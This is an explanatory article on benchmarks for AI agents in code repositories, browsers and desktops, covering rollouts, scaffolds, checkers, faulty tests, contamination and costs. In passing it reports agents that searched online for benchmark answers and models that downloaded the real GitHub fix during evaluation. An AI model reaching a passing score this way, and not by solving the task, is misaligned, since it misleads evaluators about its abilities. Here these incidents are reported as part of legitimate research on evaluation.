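# Benchmarks for AI agents in software repositories, web browsers and operating systems, and why long runs make them costly

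## What an agent benchmark is and what happens in one run

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Most early benchmarks for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, worked like a written exam. The model answered questions, and a script compared its answers with a key. An agent benchmark gives the model a job to do in a working environment, such as a code repository, a website or a desktop computer. The model acts, sees the result, and acts again, often for dozens or hundreds of rounds. When it stops, a program scores the run by checking the state of the environment.

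Inspecting the resulting state guards against an agent that merely reports success. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent announces a successful booking, but the test is whether a reservation exists in the database. Grading the result also lets the agent complete the task in its own way. In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object to older tests that compared an agent's behavior with a recorded demonstration, because those tests assumed one solution per task and marked down correct alternatives. The drawback of this freedom is that mistakes carry over. Unlike a wrong answer in an exam, which doesn't affect the next question, deleting the wrong file at step 4 leaves the agent still without that file at step 40.

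A language model takes in text, and in many cases images, and produces text, all in units called tokens. A text token is a word or part of one. The model cannot delete a file or click a button on its own, so it relies on a program called the scaffold, which builds its prompts, carries out the actions specified in its output and manages its memory of earlier rounds. The model and scaffold together are called the agent. The benchmark has a separate program, the harness, which starts environments, runs agents in them and collects the scores. Researchers use these terms differently. Liu and Han (2026) call the scaffold a "harness" in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, while Anthropic distinguishes an "agent harness" from an "evaluation harness".

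### One task from start to finish

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of browser tasks. One of the simplest is 'Post to ask "whether I need a car in NYC"', which requires the agent to post that question on a discussion forum. A rollout is one attempt by an agent at one task. First, the harness loads the starting state. The agent then receives an observation and chooses an action, which the environment carries out. This repeats until the agent stops or runs out of steps. Finally, a checker scores the result and the harness discards the environment.

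The forum in the first stage is a private copy that Zhou and colleagues made by filling open-source forum software with 127,390 posts from 95 sections of Reddit. They could not use the live site because its posts change by the hour and its defenses against bots would block some agents. Everything the forum needs, including its software and database, is stored in an image, a set of files from which a computer can start the same website repeatedly. The image runs as a container, an isolated set of processes that has its own files but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine. The agent starts logged in as a user with a history of posts and comments.

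The observation comes next. It contains the address of the current page, the list of open tabs and the content of the active tab. That content can be a screenshot, the page's raw code, or an accessibility tree, which is a compact list of the buttons, links and text on the page. Zhou and colleagues used the tree in their own runs and numbered its elements, so a button might appear as "[1582] Add to Cart". The scaffold combines the observation with the task, the permitted actions, some rules, two worked examples and the agent's previous action, and sends everything to the model.

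The model replies with text that names an action, known as a tool call, such as clicking on element 1582 or typing words into a box. The scaffold extracts the tool call from the reply, and the browser carries it out. One turn of observing and responding is a step. In WebArena, each step contains one tool call, but some newer agents make several per step. In the tests reported in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a later benchmark of long desktop tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 tool calls in 103 steps, so a step count is hard to interpret without knowing whether the agent makes one tool call per step or several.

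To post the question about the car, an agent would typically open the forum, find the New York section, start a new post, type the question and submit it. After each action it gets a fresh view of the page and can see, for example, that the form has rejected an empty title. The loop ends when the model issues a stop action or uses up its step budget, which is 30 steps in WebArena. Zhou and colleagues also ended a run early if the agent repeated the same action more than three times on the same page or produced three invalid actions in a row. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps on their desktop tasks, *OSWorld 2.0* allows up to 500, and other budgets are set in money. An agent that reaches the limit is usually still graded on what it has left behind, and usually fails.

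The checker for this task is a few lines of code. It finds the latest post and passes the agent if the post's address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC". This check is crude, since a post saying that nobody needs a car in NYC would also pass, but it is quick and gives the same result every time. Afterwards the harness can delete the container and start another from the image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. This reset can safely be skipped after a task that only looks something up, but not after this one, because the old post would still be there for the next rollout and the checker could pass an agent that had done nothing.

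The run leaves behind a trajectory, the record of every observation, model output, action and result. The score here does not depend on the trajectory, but reading it is often the only way to find out why an agent failed. Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, criticizes end-state scoring in general because an agent that mistypes and an agent that misses the button it aims for both get a zero, though they need different fixes. Trajectories can also reveal that an agent passed for the wrong reason. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, searched their logs and found agents looking up the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task.

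Desktop and repository tasks go through the same five stages, but these are implemented differently. A desktop task needs more isolation than a container usually gives, so Xie and colleagues run each one in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The harness restores a saved snapshot of that machine, downloads the task's files and opens the right programs. The agent then uses the mouse and keyboard until it declares the task done or impossible. A repository task starts from a codebase as it was before somebody fixed a particular bug. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands, and the checker runs the project's tests on the edited code.

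### The first benchmarks and their first scores

Three benchmarks set this pattern within nine months. The first, WebArena, was released in July 2023 and has 812 tasks on copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store's administration pages. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, completed 14.41% of them. Five computer science graduate students completed 78.24% of a sample of the tasks, taking 110 seconds per task on average.

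*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) followed in October with 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 popular Python projects, each with the tests that came with the real fix. Anthropic's Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of them. A keyword search picked out some files that looked relevant, and the model read them and wrote one code change without running anything or seeing a result, so the figure does not measure an agent's performance.

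OSWorld was released in April 2024 with 369 desktop tasks. Its best agent completed 12.24% of them, while students who had not used the software before completed 72.36%. By August 2026, the top agent on the repaired version of OSWorld scored 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of up to 99.4% on a harder successor to SWE-bench.

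By the spring of 2024, agents that work in the observe-act loop were attempting SWE-bench too. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave models a scaffold with commands for searching, viewing and editing files. GPT-4 Turbo had resolved 1.31% of the tasks when it wrote a single change from retrieved files. With the scaffold it resolved 12.47%, and the average cost of a solved task rose from $0.13 to $1.59.

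### What a score measures

Both of those tests used GPT-4 Turbo, so the figures depend on more than the model. Letting it act at all made the largest difference, but details of the scaffold also mattered. On a 300-task subset, GPT-4 Turbo scored 11% with only a plain command line and 18% with the purpose-built commands in Yang and colleagues' scaffold. Zhou and colleagues at first included a sentence telling their agents how to answer if a task was impossible, and GPT-4 then gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that were possible. Deleting that sentence raised its overall score from 11.70% to 14.41%.

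*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that such gaps persist with stronger models. It cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. Liu and Han are more skeptical. They note that almost all such comparisons rest on one run of each pairing of model and scaffold, and that repeating an identical run also changes the score. So they ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds and reran the same pairings as a control. On 45 hard repository tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Rerunning the same agent also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%.

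That looks like the best evidence available for repository tasks, and it suggests that swapping one mature scaffold for another mostly changes the cost, by a factor of three to four for one model. There were exceptions, in no predictable direction. The scaffold OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another model. The finding also doesn't hold for every kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured the agreement between model rankings under different scaffolds. Its estimates range from 0.852 on a benchmark about reproducing research code to 0.151 on a benchmark of web tasks, where changing the scaffold could reorder the models, though the second estimate is very uncertain.

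A score also depends on the step limit and the environment. Xie and colleagues stopped their agents at 15 steps in 2024. The 86.0% that Yutori lists for Claude Fable 5 in August 2026 was achieved with a limit of 100 steps, on tasks that the benchmark's maintainers had since repaired. Better models surely explain most of the rise from 12%, but the two figures come from different tests. A higher limit helps only an agent that can use the extra steps. On *OSWorld 2.0*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 14% with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps.

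An open internet connection in the environment can invalidate a result. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub, which hosts the projects, in 71% of their rollouts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the connection. Readers can therefore compare scores only if each is reported with the model, the scaffold, the budget, and the exact version and configuration of the environment.

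### What a longer rollout costs

An exam question costs one reply. A rollout costs a reply at every step, and three expenses grow with its length.

Tokens are the most visible cost. At each step the scaffold normally resends the history of earlier steps to the model, so the input grows as the agent works. Kapoor and colleagues say a typical agent rollout uses hundreds of thousands of tokens, and they paid about $40,000 for 21,730 rollouts on nine benchmarks, a little under $2 each. Longer tasks and stronger models cost far more. Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest reasoning setting, averaged about $72 per task on *OSWorld 2.0*, or roughly $7,800 for one pass through the 108 tasks.

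Elapsed time grows with the number of steps because the agent must see the result of each action before choosing the next. The *OSWorld 2.0* harness also waits three seconds after every action so that the screen can settle. Claude Opus 4.7, when limited to one action per step, averaged 318 actions per task, so the pauses added about 16 minutes per rollout to the time the model spent producing its replies.

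Each rollout occupies a container or virtual machine, which must hold its state until the checker has finished, even during the long stretches when it is idle because the model is still writing. Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluations from weeks to hours by spreading rollouts over hundreds of virtual machines. Running rollouts in parallel shortens the wait for results, but each one still occupies its own machine for as long as it lasts.

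## Repository tasks: SWE-bench and its successors

Writing a realistic programming task from scratch takes an expert hours or days. Jimenez and colleagues avoided most of that work in SWE-bench by reusing problems that programmers had already solved. Open-source projects publish their code in repositories, many of them on GitHub, where users open issues to report bugs or request features. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests. If the maintainers approve the change, they merge it. A merged pull request therefore supplies a description of a problem, a solution and tests that can check other solutions, which is most of what a benchmark task needs.

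### How a resolved issue becomes a task

Jimenez and colleagues started with 93,139 pull requests from the benchmark's 12 Python projects. They kept only merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, which left 11,407. For each one, they reset the repository to its base commit, the saved version of the code from which the programmer had started the fix. They used the text of the issue as the agent's instructions, leaving out comments posted after work on the fix began, since those could give away the solution.

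SWE-bench splits each pull request into two patches, which are files that list the lines of code to add and remove. Changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path go into the test patch. All other changes go into the gold patch, which is the human-written solution. The agent sees neither patch.

Old code also needs the software it originally ran on, including the right version of Python. Jimenez and colleagues worked out these requirements by hand for each release of each project. Harnesses now usually package the required software as a container image.

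In the last stage, Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests on the old code with the test patch in place, then applied the gold patch and ran them again. Tests that failed before the fix and passed after it are called fail-to-pass tests, and they show whether a patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests, which passed both times, show whether a patch has broken something else. The researchers dropped every task that had no fail-to-pass test or that would not install and run. This left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from the web framework Django. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

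To score an agent, the harness applies its patch to a fresh copy of the old code, adds the hidden tests and runs them. Call the fail-to-pass tests F and the pass-to-pass tests P. Let pass(t) be 1 if test t passes, and 0 if it fails or does not run. The success rule is then:

resolved = ∏ pass(t), over every test t in F ∪ P

A task counts as resolved only if every test passes. The benchmark score is the share of tasks resolved.

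### One task from Django

The task django-11099 began with a bug report, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, in which Grosse explained that Django accepted usernames ending in a newline, the invisible character that starts a new line of text. Two validators, one for plain English letters and one for other alphabets, checked usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which should allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python, the `$` at the end also matches just before a final newline. The gold patch changes two lines, one in each validator, to replace `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

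The copy of the task on Hugging Face lists three fail-to-pass tests. Two of them, `test_ascii_validator` and `test_unicode_validator`, each check one validator. In a later copy of the test file, Debian's *test_validators.py*, each test has a list of valid usernames, such as "glenn", and a list of invalid ones, which includes "trailingnewline" followed by a newline. The old code accepts that name, so both tests fail. The third test checks the wording of a message about passwords, which has no obvious connection to the bug. It was probably included by accident because of how the software read the test logs. The lists of fail-to-pass tests record whatever changed between two runs, without anyone choosing their contents.

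An agent that makes the same two changes passes every test and resolves the task. Grosse had suggested a slightly different pattern, with `\A` in place of `^`, which would also pass because the two symbols behave identically here. An agent that repairs only the validator for English letters fails `test_unicode_validator` and scores 0, although it has fixed half the problem. Rejecting all usernames would also fail, because the same tests check that "glenn" is still valid. An agent that fixed both validators but broke the minimum length for passwords would fail a pass-to-pass test.

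This task is easy because Grosse's report contains the solution almost verbatim. Other tasks leave the agent much more to work out. The average repository in SWE-bench has about 438,000 lines of code, and the average gold patch changes 33 of them.

### Verified and its faulty tests

Many of the original tasks were unfair. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some tests rejected correct fixes, some issues were too vague to act on, and some tests failed because of how the environment was set up. In 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three experts judging each one independently. The 500 problems they approved became SWE-bench Verified, and for the next year and a half AI companies routinely quoted a Verified score when they released a model.

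Most tasks in Verified would take a human an hour or less. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard puts 194 of them under 15 minutes, 261 between 15 minutes and an hour, and 45 above an hour.

The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. Of these 138 tasks, 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description.

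The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. In pylint-4551, a user asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The real fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem without using it fails before the tests can start. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to catch such cases by dropping tasks whose tests caused import errors on the old code, but this one stayed in the benchmark.

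In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, the task sympy-18199 comes from a pull request that fixed three issues with one function in an algebra library. The agent's instructions describe only one of them, a missing root of an equation. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

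The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of Verified. If those 82 tasks were truly impossible, no agent could score above 84%. Yet by September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% on Vals AI's leaderboard. At that score it failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that the engineers considered faulty.

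### Signs that models remember the answers

A strong model might infer some of the hidden requirements from how a project's programmers usually write code. It might also reproduce the real fix, because the issues, the fixes and the benchmark itself are all public and its training data may include them. This problem is known as contamination.

OpenAI found signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue does not call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter's name and the approximate Django version that introduced it.

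To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 test GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on every task in Verified. GPT-5 received the task's description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to try different ways of eliciting task-specific information from the model being tested. A judge model rated how much came out. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. Given only the identifier django-11099, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the username issue and the gold patch, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another project's code word for word.

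GPT-5 was given the answers, so it could have leaked them in its questions. OpenAI used another judge model to check for that, and staff reviewed the published examples by hand. The evidence that all three models had seen some of the solutions is therefore good. It is much less clear how many points this added to their scores, because OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected tasks, and a model that can recite a patch when prompted doesn't necessarily use it while working. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing models' results on fixes from before and after the start of that year, and found little difference for most models. But those models solved under 5% of the tasks, so there were few successes to compare.

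Scores also rise for reasons other than memory. In February 2026 Epoch AI switched its leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified*, to a better scaffold, repaired environments and higher token limits, and scores went up significantly. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress among the best models. It stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

### SWE-bench Pro: longer tasks, similar faults

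Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, set out to make tasks that were harder and less likely to appear in training data. They noted that 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need a change of only one or two lines. Their own gold patches average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, and they excluded the smallest changes. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three sets:

- a public set of 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories;
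- a held-out set of 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories, which they keep private to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public tasks;
- a commercial set of 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that they bought from startups.

The open-source sets use projects whose licenses require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code, because AI companies were expected to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. The licenses may deter training but can't prevent it, since the code is still public. The private codebases offer much better protection.

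To avoid failures like the one in pylint-4551, Deng and colleagues had people rewrite each description and add a list of requirements based on the tests. One task is to add Google Books as a backup source of data for Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalog. Its requirements name the new function, `stage_from_google_books`, and specify that the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google returns several matches.

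When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. The models' difficulty with unclear requests probably also contributed, but the drop does not measure that alone.

Scale AI's launch announcement for its benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro*, reports a best score of 23.3% on the public set. Most leading models were scoring above 70% on Verified at the time. Eight months later the best score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too. Some of that rise comes from the limits Scale AI set on the first tests. Deng and colleagues report the same 23.3% for runs that stopped after 50 steps or $2 of spending. With the step limit alone, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 41.8%, compared with 25.9% under both limits.

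The audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, began with an automated filter that used the instructions, the tests and models' failed attempts to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents that could access the code and run the tests then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review of the flagged tasks, five engineers identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the public set. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

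Overly strict tests and missing requirements were again among the main faults, despite the work that had gone into the descriptions. Some descriptions pointed the agent toward the wrong behavior. Other tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the share that the agents reported.

Weak tests raise scores while strict ones lower them, so an estimate of 30% broken tasks doesn't put the highest honest score at 70%. The estimate may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. It may also be too high, because the engineers could consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

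OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro for a reason that applies to every benchmark built from old pull requests. Programmers write tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and have no reason to allow for solutions that nobody proposed. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. Contamination was a smaller problem in Pro than in Verified. OpenAI found some cases, but no model could reproduce a complete gold patch.

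### Terminal-Bench, the command-line relative

Terminal-Bench's contributors write its tasks themselves. The tasks cover almost anything a person can do by typing commands into a computer, such as compiling old software, training a small model or repairing a misconfigured server. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task consists of an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution that proves the task is possible. The tests check the container's final state, so an agent doesn't have to produce a patch.

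Handwritten tasks have faults too. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, examined the 89 tasks of version 2.0 with automated checks and a model judge, and found defects in 28 of them. Some instructions were too specific, some tests were too loose, and some environments had changed since release because they depended on outside software that had been updated. The repaired tasks became version 2.1.

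The repairs raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed their order. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Changing the scaffold made a larger difference. With the same OpenAI model, switching from OpenAI's own Codex to a plainer scaffold cut the score by as much as 29.9 points, although Buchanan and colleagues attribute this to time limits and found that a larger budget closed the gap.

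Terminal-Bench's maintainers now treat it as software that needs regular updates. Version 3.0, released in July 2026, replaced the old tasks with 74 harder ones, and version 4.0 followed in August with 66. According to the release notes for version 4.0, the maintainers removed eight tasks. Two had become too easy, which the maintainers define as every latest-generation model solving the task five times out of five. Models refused to attempt two others, two had solutions available online, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The maintainers also repaired 19 tasks and set new time limits and computing resources for every task.

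Version numbers now show what a change means for existing results. A version has three numbers, as in 4.0.0:

- A change in the first number means that agents must run again, because something that affects their work is different. Examples are new tasks, reworded instructions and different computing resources.
- A change in the middle number affects only the checker, for example because a test was too strict. Researchers can regrade the results they have saved.
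- A change in the last number covers matters such as documentation, and old scores remain valid.

When version 3.0 came out, Terminal-Bench listed Claude Fable 5 at 33.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.4%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports 44.5% and 37.3% for the same models on the new version. Chance may account for part of the difference, but a reader who compared a 3.0 score with a 4.0 score could easily mistake a change in the benchmark for an improvement in the model.

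### Scores in late 2026

The highest published scores now range from just over 50% to nearly 100%, depending on the benchmark and who ran the test. The figures for SWE-bench Pro come from Morph, an AI vendor that compares Scale AI's runs in a standard setup with the scores AI companies report for themselves.

| Benchmark | Best score | Model and setup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 97.0% | Claude Opus 5, simple scaffold | Vals AI |
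| SWE-bench Pro, public set | 89.9% | Claude Opus 5.5, company-reported | Morph |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | 61.5% | Muse Spark 1.1, Scale AI's setup | Morph |
| SWE-bench Pro, commercial set | 51.5% | Muse Spark 1.1, Scale AI's setup | Morph |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 64.8% | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | Snorkel AI |

Morph attributes the spread in the Pro scores to scaffolds and the choice of task set, but the top two scores also come from different models. Several of the strongest systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, appear on neither list, which suggests that companies are losing interest in the benchmark. Vals AI no longer runs new models on Verified because scores are so close to the maximum.

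Terminal-Bench 4.0 still separates the leading models. Claude Opus 5.5 leads, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 61.8%, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at 58.2% each. Snorkel AI gives a margin of error of about three points for each score, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

The scores that companies report for their own models can depend on details of how the tests were run. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) compared the Terminal-Bench 2.1 results that OpenAI and Anthropic published in June 2026. Anthropic reported 84.3% for Claude Fable 5, but on 20.9% of the attempts the model refused the task for safety reasons and the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over. The score therefore describes what a customer would get, not the performance of Fable 5 alone.

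### What passing the tests leaves out

A task counts as resolved when a change to the code passes a set of hidden tests. In a real project, the maintainers would also review the change, and they might reject a working patch that duplicates existing code, ignores the project's conventions or will be hard to modify later. They would also answer questions about what the user wanted, whereas a benchmark task has to state everything in advance. *TerminalWorld* (2026) similarly argues that the tasks in terminal benchmarks often differ from developers' routine work.

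Many successors to SWE-bench widen the range of tasks but keep the same kind of test. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists versions for Java and other languages, for issues that include screenshots and for adding new features. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes SWE-rebench, which continually collects fresh issues so that models are less likely to have seen them. The same paper covers DeepSWE, with 113 newly written tasks whose solutions never entered the projects' public code, and SWE-Bench ProMax, with 170 tasks about reorganizing code without changing what it does. These benchmarks address contamination and variety, but they don't measure whether the code is worth merging.

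FrontierCode is one of two newer benchmarks that try to measure directly whether maintainers would accept a change. More than 20 open-source maintainers defined the faults that would make them refuse one, and a solution must avoid all of those faults to pass. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* puts the effort at 40 hours for each of the 150 tasks. It claims 81% fewer false positives (bad solutions that pass) than SWE-bench Pro and says that even the most capable models struggle. Cognition sells a coding agent and built the benchmark itself, so independent replication would make the comparison more convincing.

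Senior SWE-bench counts a solution as "tasteful" only if the patch works, does well on a list of criteria graded by a model, and is less than twice as long as the human solution. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5.5 first, at 39.3%, less than half of its reported score on SWE-bench Pro. Because the tasks are different and the grading is shaky, the difference in scores may not reflect a large gap between working code and good code.

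*Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* tested the grading by having the same judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same solutions ten more times. Its verdict on taste differed from the official one 23% of the time. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged them instead, the number of solutions judged tasteful fell by more than half. The length rule also causes questionable failures. In one task, the human solution changed a single line, and Claude Opus 4.7 failed for making what appears to be the same change spread over several lines for readability.

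## Browser tasks: WebArena and its successors

Repository benchmarks take their tasks and tests from old pull requests. Nobody keeps a comparable record of what people do in a browser, so researchers who test web agents have to write the tasks and checks themselves. They also have to choose between running their own copies of websites and sending the agent to the real ones, and that choice affects how far anyone can repeat, compare or trust the results.

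### Building WebArena

Zhou and colleagues chose WebArena's sites by sorting about 200 examples from their own browser histories. They identified four main kinds of site and set up one of each with open-source software: the forum described earlier, a shop with about 90,000 products, the administration pages of an online store, and a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab with 300 repositories. They also added a map of the northeastern United States, an offline copy of English Wikipedia, a calculator, a scratchpad and some user manuals.

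The agent's shop account, like its forum account, has a history, with more than 35 orders over two years. The agent can answer a question such as "When was the last time I bought shampoo" only by checking the order history.

WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates with blanks, each filled in 3.3 ways on average. In some tasks the agent must answer a question, and in others it must reach a certain page or change content or settings. A few are deliberately impossible. In one, the agent must find the shop's phone number, which appears nowhere on the site, so the correct response is "N/A".

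Writing tasks from templates saves work but makes the benchmark's 812 tasks less varied. Tasks from the same template can still differ a lot in difficulty. For "Fork metaseq", the agent has to copy one repository, while for "Fork all repos from Facebook" it has to repeat the job many times. GPT-4 solved every version of only four of the 61 templates that Zhou and colleagues charted.

### What the agent sees and what it can do

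WebArena's three page formats differ in length and in what they leave out.

| Format | What the model receives | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page structure | The page's HTML code, as a tree of elements | Most complete text version | Very long |
| Accessibility tree | The role, text and properties of the elements that matter to a user | Shorter, keeps the structure | Leaves out most of the page's appearance |
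| Screenshot | A picture of the page | Shows images and layout | Needs a model that can read images |

Web pages are long enough that the choice of format affects cost. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) describes BrowserGym, a common framework for running web agents that provides all three formats at every step. One such observation routinely exceeds 20,000 tokens. WebArena can show only the part of the page that would fit on the screen, which shortens the input but forces the agent to scroll.

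*WebChoreArena* (2025) adds 532 tasks to WebArena's sites that are more tedious than the originals, such as collecting many figures and doing arithmetic with them. An agent can solve 451 of them whichever format it receives the page in, 69 only with the accessibility tree, and 12 only with screenshots. Agents would presumably need screenshots more often on sites built around photos or diagrams.

The agent acts through a short list of commands:

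- On the page, it can click, hover, type, press a key combination, scroll or do nothing.
- With tabs, it can open a new one, switch to another or close the current one.
- With addresses, it can go to a given address, back or forward.

If a task asks for an answer, the agent includes it in the command that ends the run. The agent selects a page element by giving either the element's number or its screen coordinates. Numbers are easier for the model because it picks an item from a list instead of judging a position in an image.

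### From instruction to verdict

One information task reads "Find the customer name and email with phone number 8015551212". An agent would typically open the customer list in the store's administration pages, search for the number, read the matching row and issue the stop command with its answer. The checker passes any answer that includes both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com". An answer with only the name scores 0, but an agent that pasted in the entire customer list would pass.

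Other questions require an exact match. When the task is to name the customer with the most cancellations, the agent must answer "Samantha Jones", and a full sentence containing the name would fail. When answers can take many forms, such as walking and driving times, GPT-4 judges whether the agent's answer means the same as the stored one. Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of these judgments by hand and agreed with 39.

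For navigation tasks, the checker can compare the address of the agent's final page with the expected one. In the task "Checkout merge requests assigned to me" (merge requests are GitLab's name for pull requests), the agent passes only if the address exactly matches that of the merge-request list for the user, byteblaze. An agent that reached the same list through an address with a harmless extra parameter would fail.

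For tasks that change a site, a small program checks the result. One such task asks the agent to plan a tour of Pittsburgh's art museums and save it in a code repository. The agent has to find the museums on Wikipedia, look up their locations on the map, work out an efficient route and write it into the repository's README file, the page that introduces a project. The program then opens that repository and checks its contents. An agent that found the best route but saved it in the wrong repository would fail.

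Such a program first finds the relevant content with a database query, a request to the site's software or a line of JavaScript that reads the page. It then checks that content for required words. The check on the car question in the first section works this way.

### Why the sites need resetting

When an agent adds a museum tour to a README in WebArena's GitLab site, the edit remains after the rollout ends. If the harness leaves the site running, every later agent works on the edited version.

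This can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Suppose the agent follows the instruction "Delete the reviews from the scammer Yoke", and a later task asks how many reviews the same product has. The stored answer still includes the deleted reviews, so an agent that counts correctly gets a zero. Leftover changes can also produce a false pass, as with the old forum post in the first section. The score then depends on the order of the tasks and on the agent's earlier mistakes. Two agents working on the same copy at once can interfere with each other in the same way.

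Even a task that only requires reading data can change a site, because the agent may press the wrong button. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) calls for a reset before each new agent's evaluation, which stops one agent's changes from affecting another's results but still lets an agent's changes affect its own later tasks. The safest policy is to use a fresh site for every task, as Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues do in *WebArena-Pro* (2026).

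### What WebArena Verified changed

*WebArena Verified* (El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) kept the original sites but audited all 812 tasks. It clarified ambiguous instructions, repaired checks that didn't match the task and replaced the search for matching text with a comparison that accounts for data type.

*Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the documentation for the new version published by the software company ServiceNow, shows how one task is scored. The instruction is "Get the monthly count of successful orders 01/2023-05/2023". The agent must return a structured answer with three main fields: the type of work it did (retrieving, changing or navigating), whether it succeeded, and the data. In the example, the data mixes "Jan" and "Feb" with "March". The checker converts each month to its full name in lowercase and each count to a number. It then compares the result with the stored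 answer, which is 12, 7, 5, 9 and 5 orders for January to May, and gives the task a score of 1 because everything matches.

Similar rules handle dates, currencies and addresses, so the checker no longer needs a model to judge answers. For an impossible task, the agent has to choose a specific reason, such as "not found" or "permission denied", whereas the original accepted "N/A".

For tasks that change a site, El Hattami and colleagues at ServiceNow check the server's state. Their checker also uses a network trace, a recording of the requests the browser sends and the replies it gets. To grade "Open my todos page", it searches the trace for a visit to the address ending in "/dashboard/todos". This method works the same way on every site and doesn't break when a page's layout changes. Researchers can also use the trace to grade a run after shutting the sites down.

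The new rules catch some false passes. The original checker looked only at the page's address, so on tasks that required data, it could pass an agent that had only opened the right page. The new checker also requires the agent to report that it retrieved something. However, an agent can now do the work but fail because it labels it wrongly. ServiceNow argues that modern models rarely have trouble producing the required format.

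El Hattami and colleagues measured about 11% fewer false negatives (correct work marked as wrong) on their baseline agent. That is a useful correction, but it's hard to know from one agent how much other agents' scores would change.

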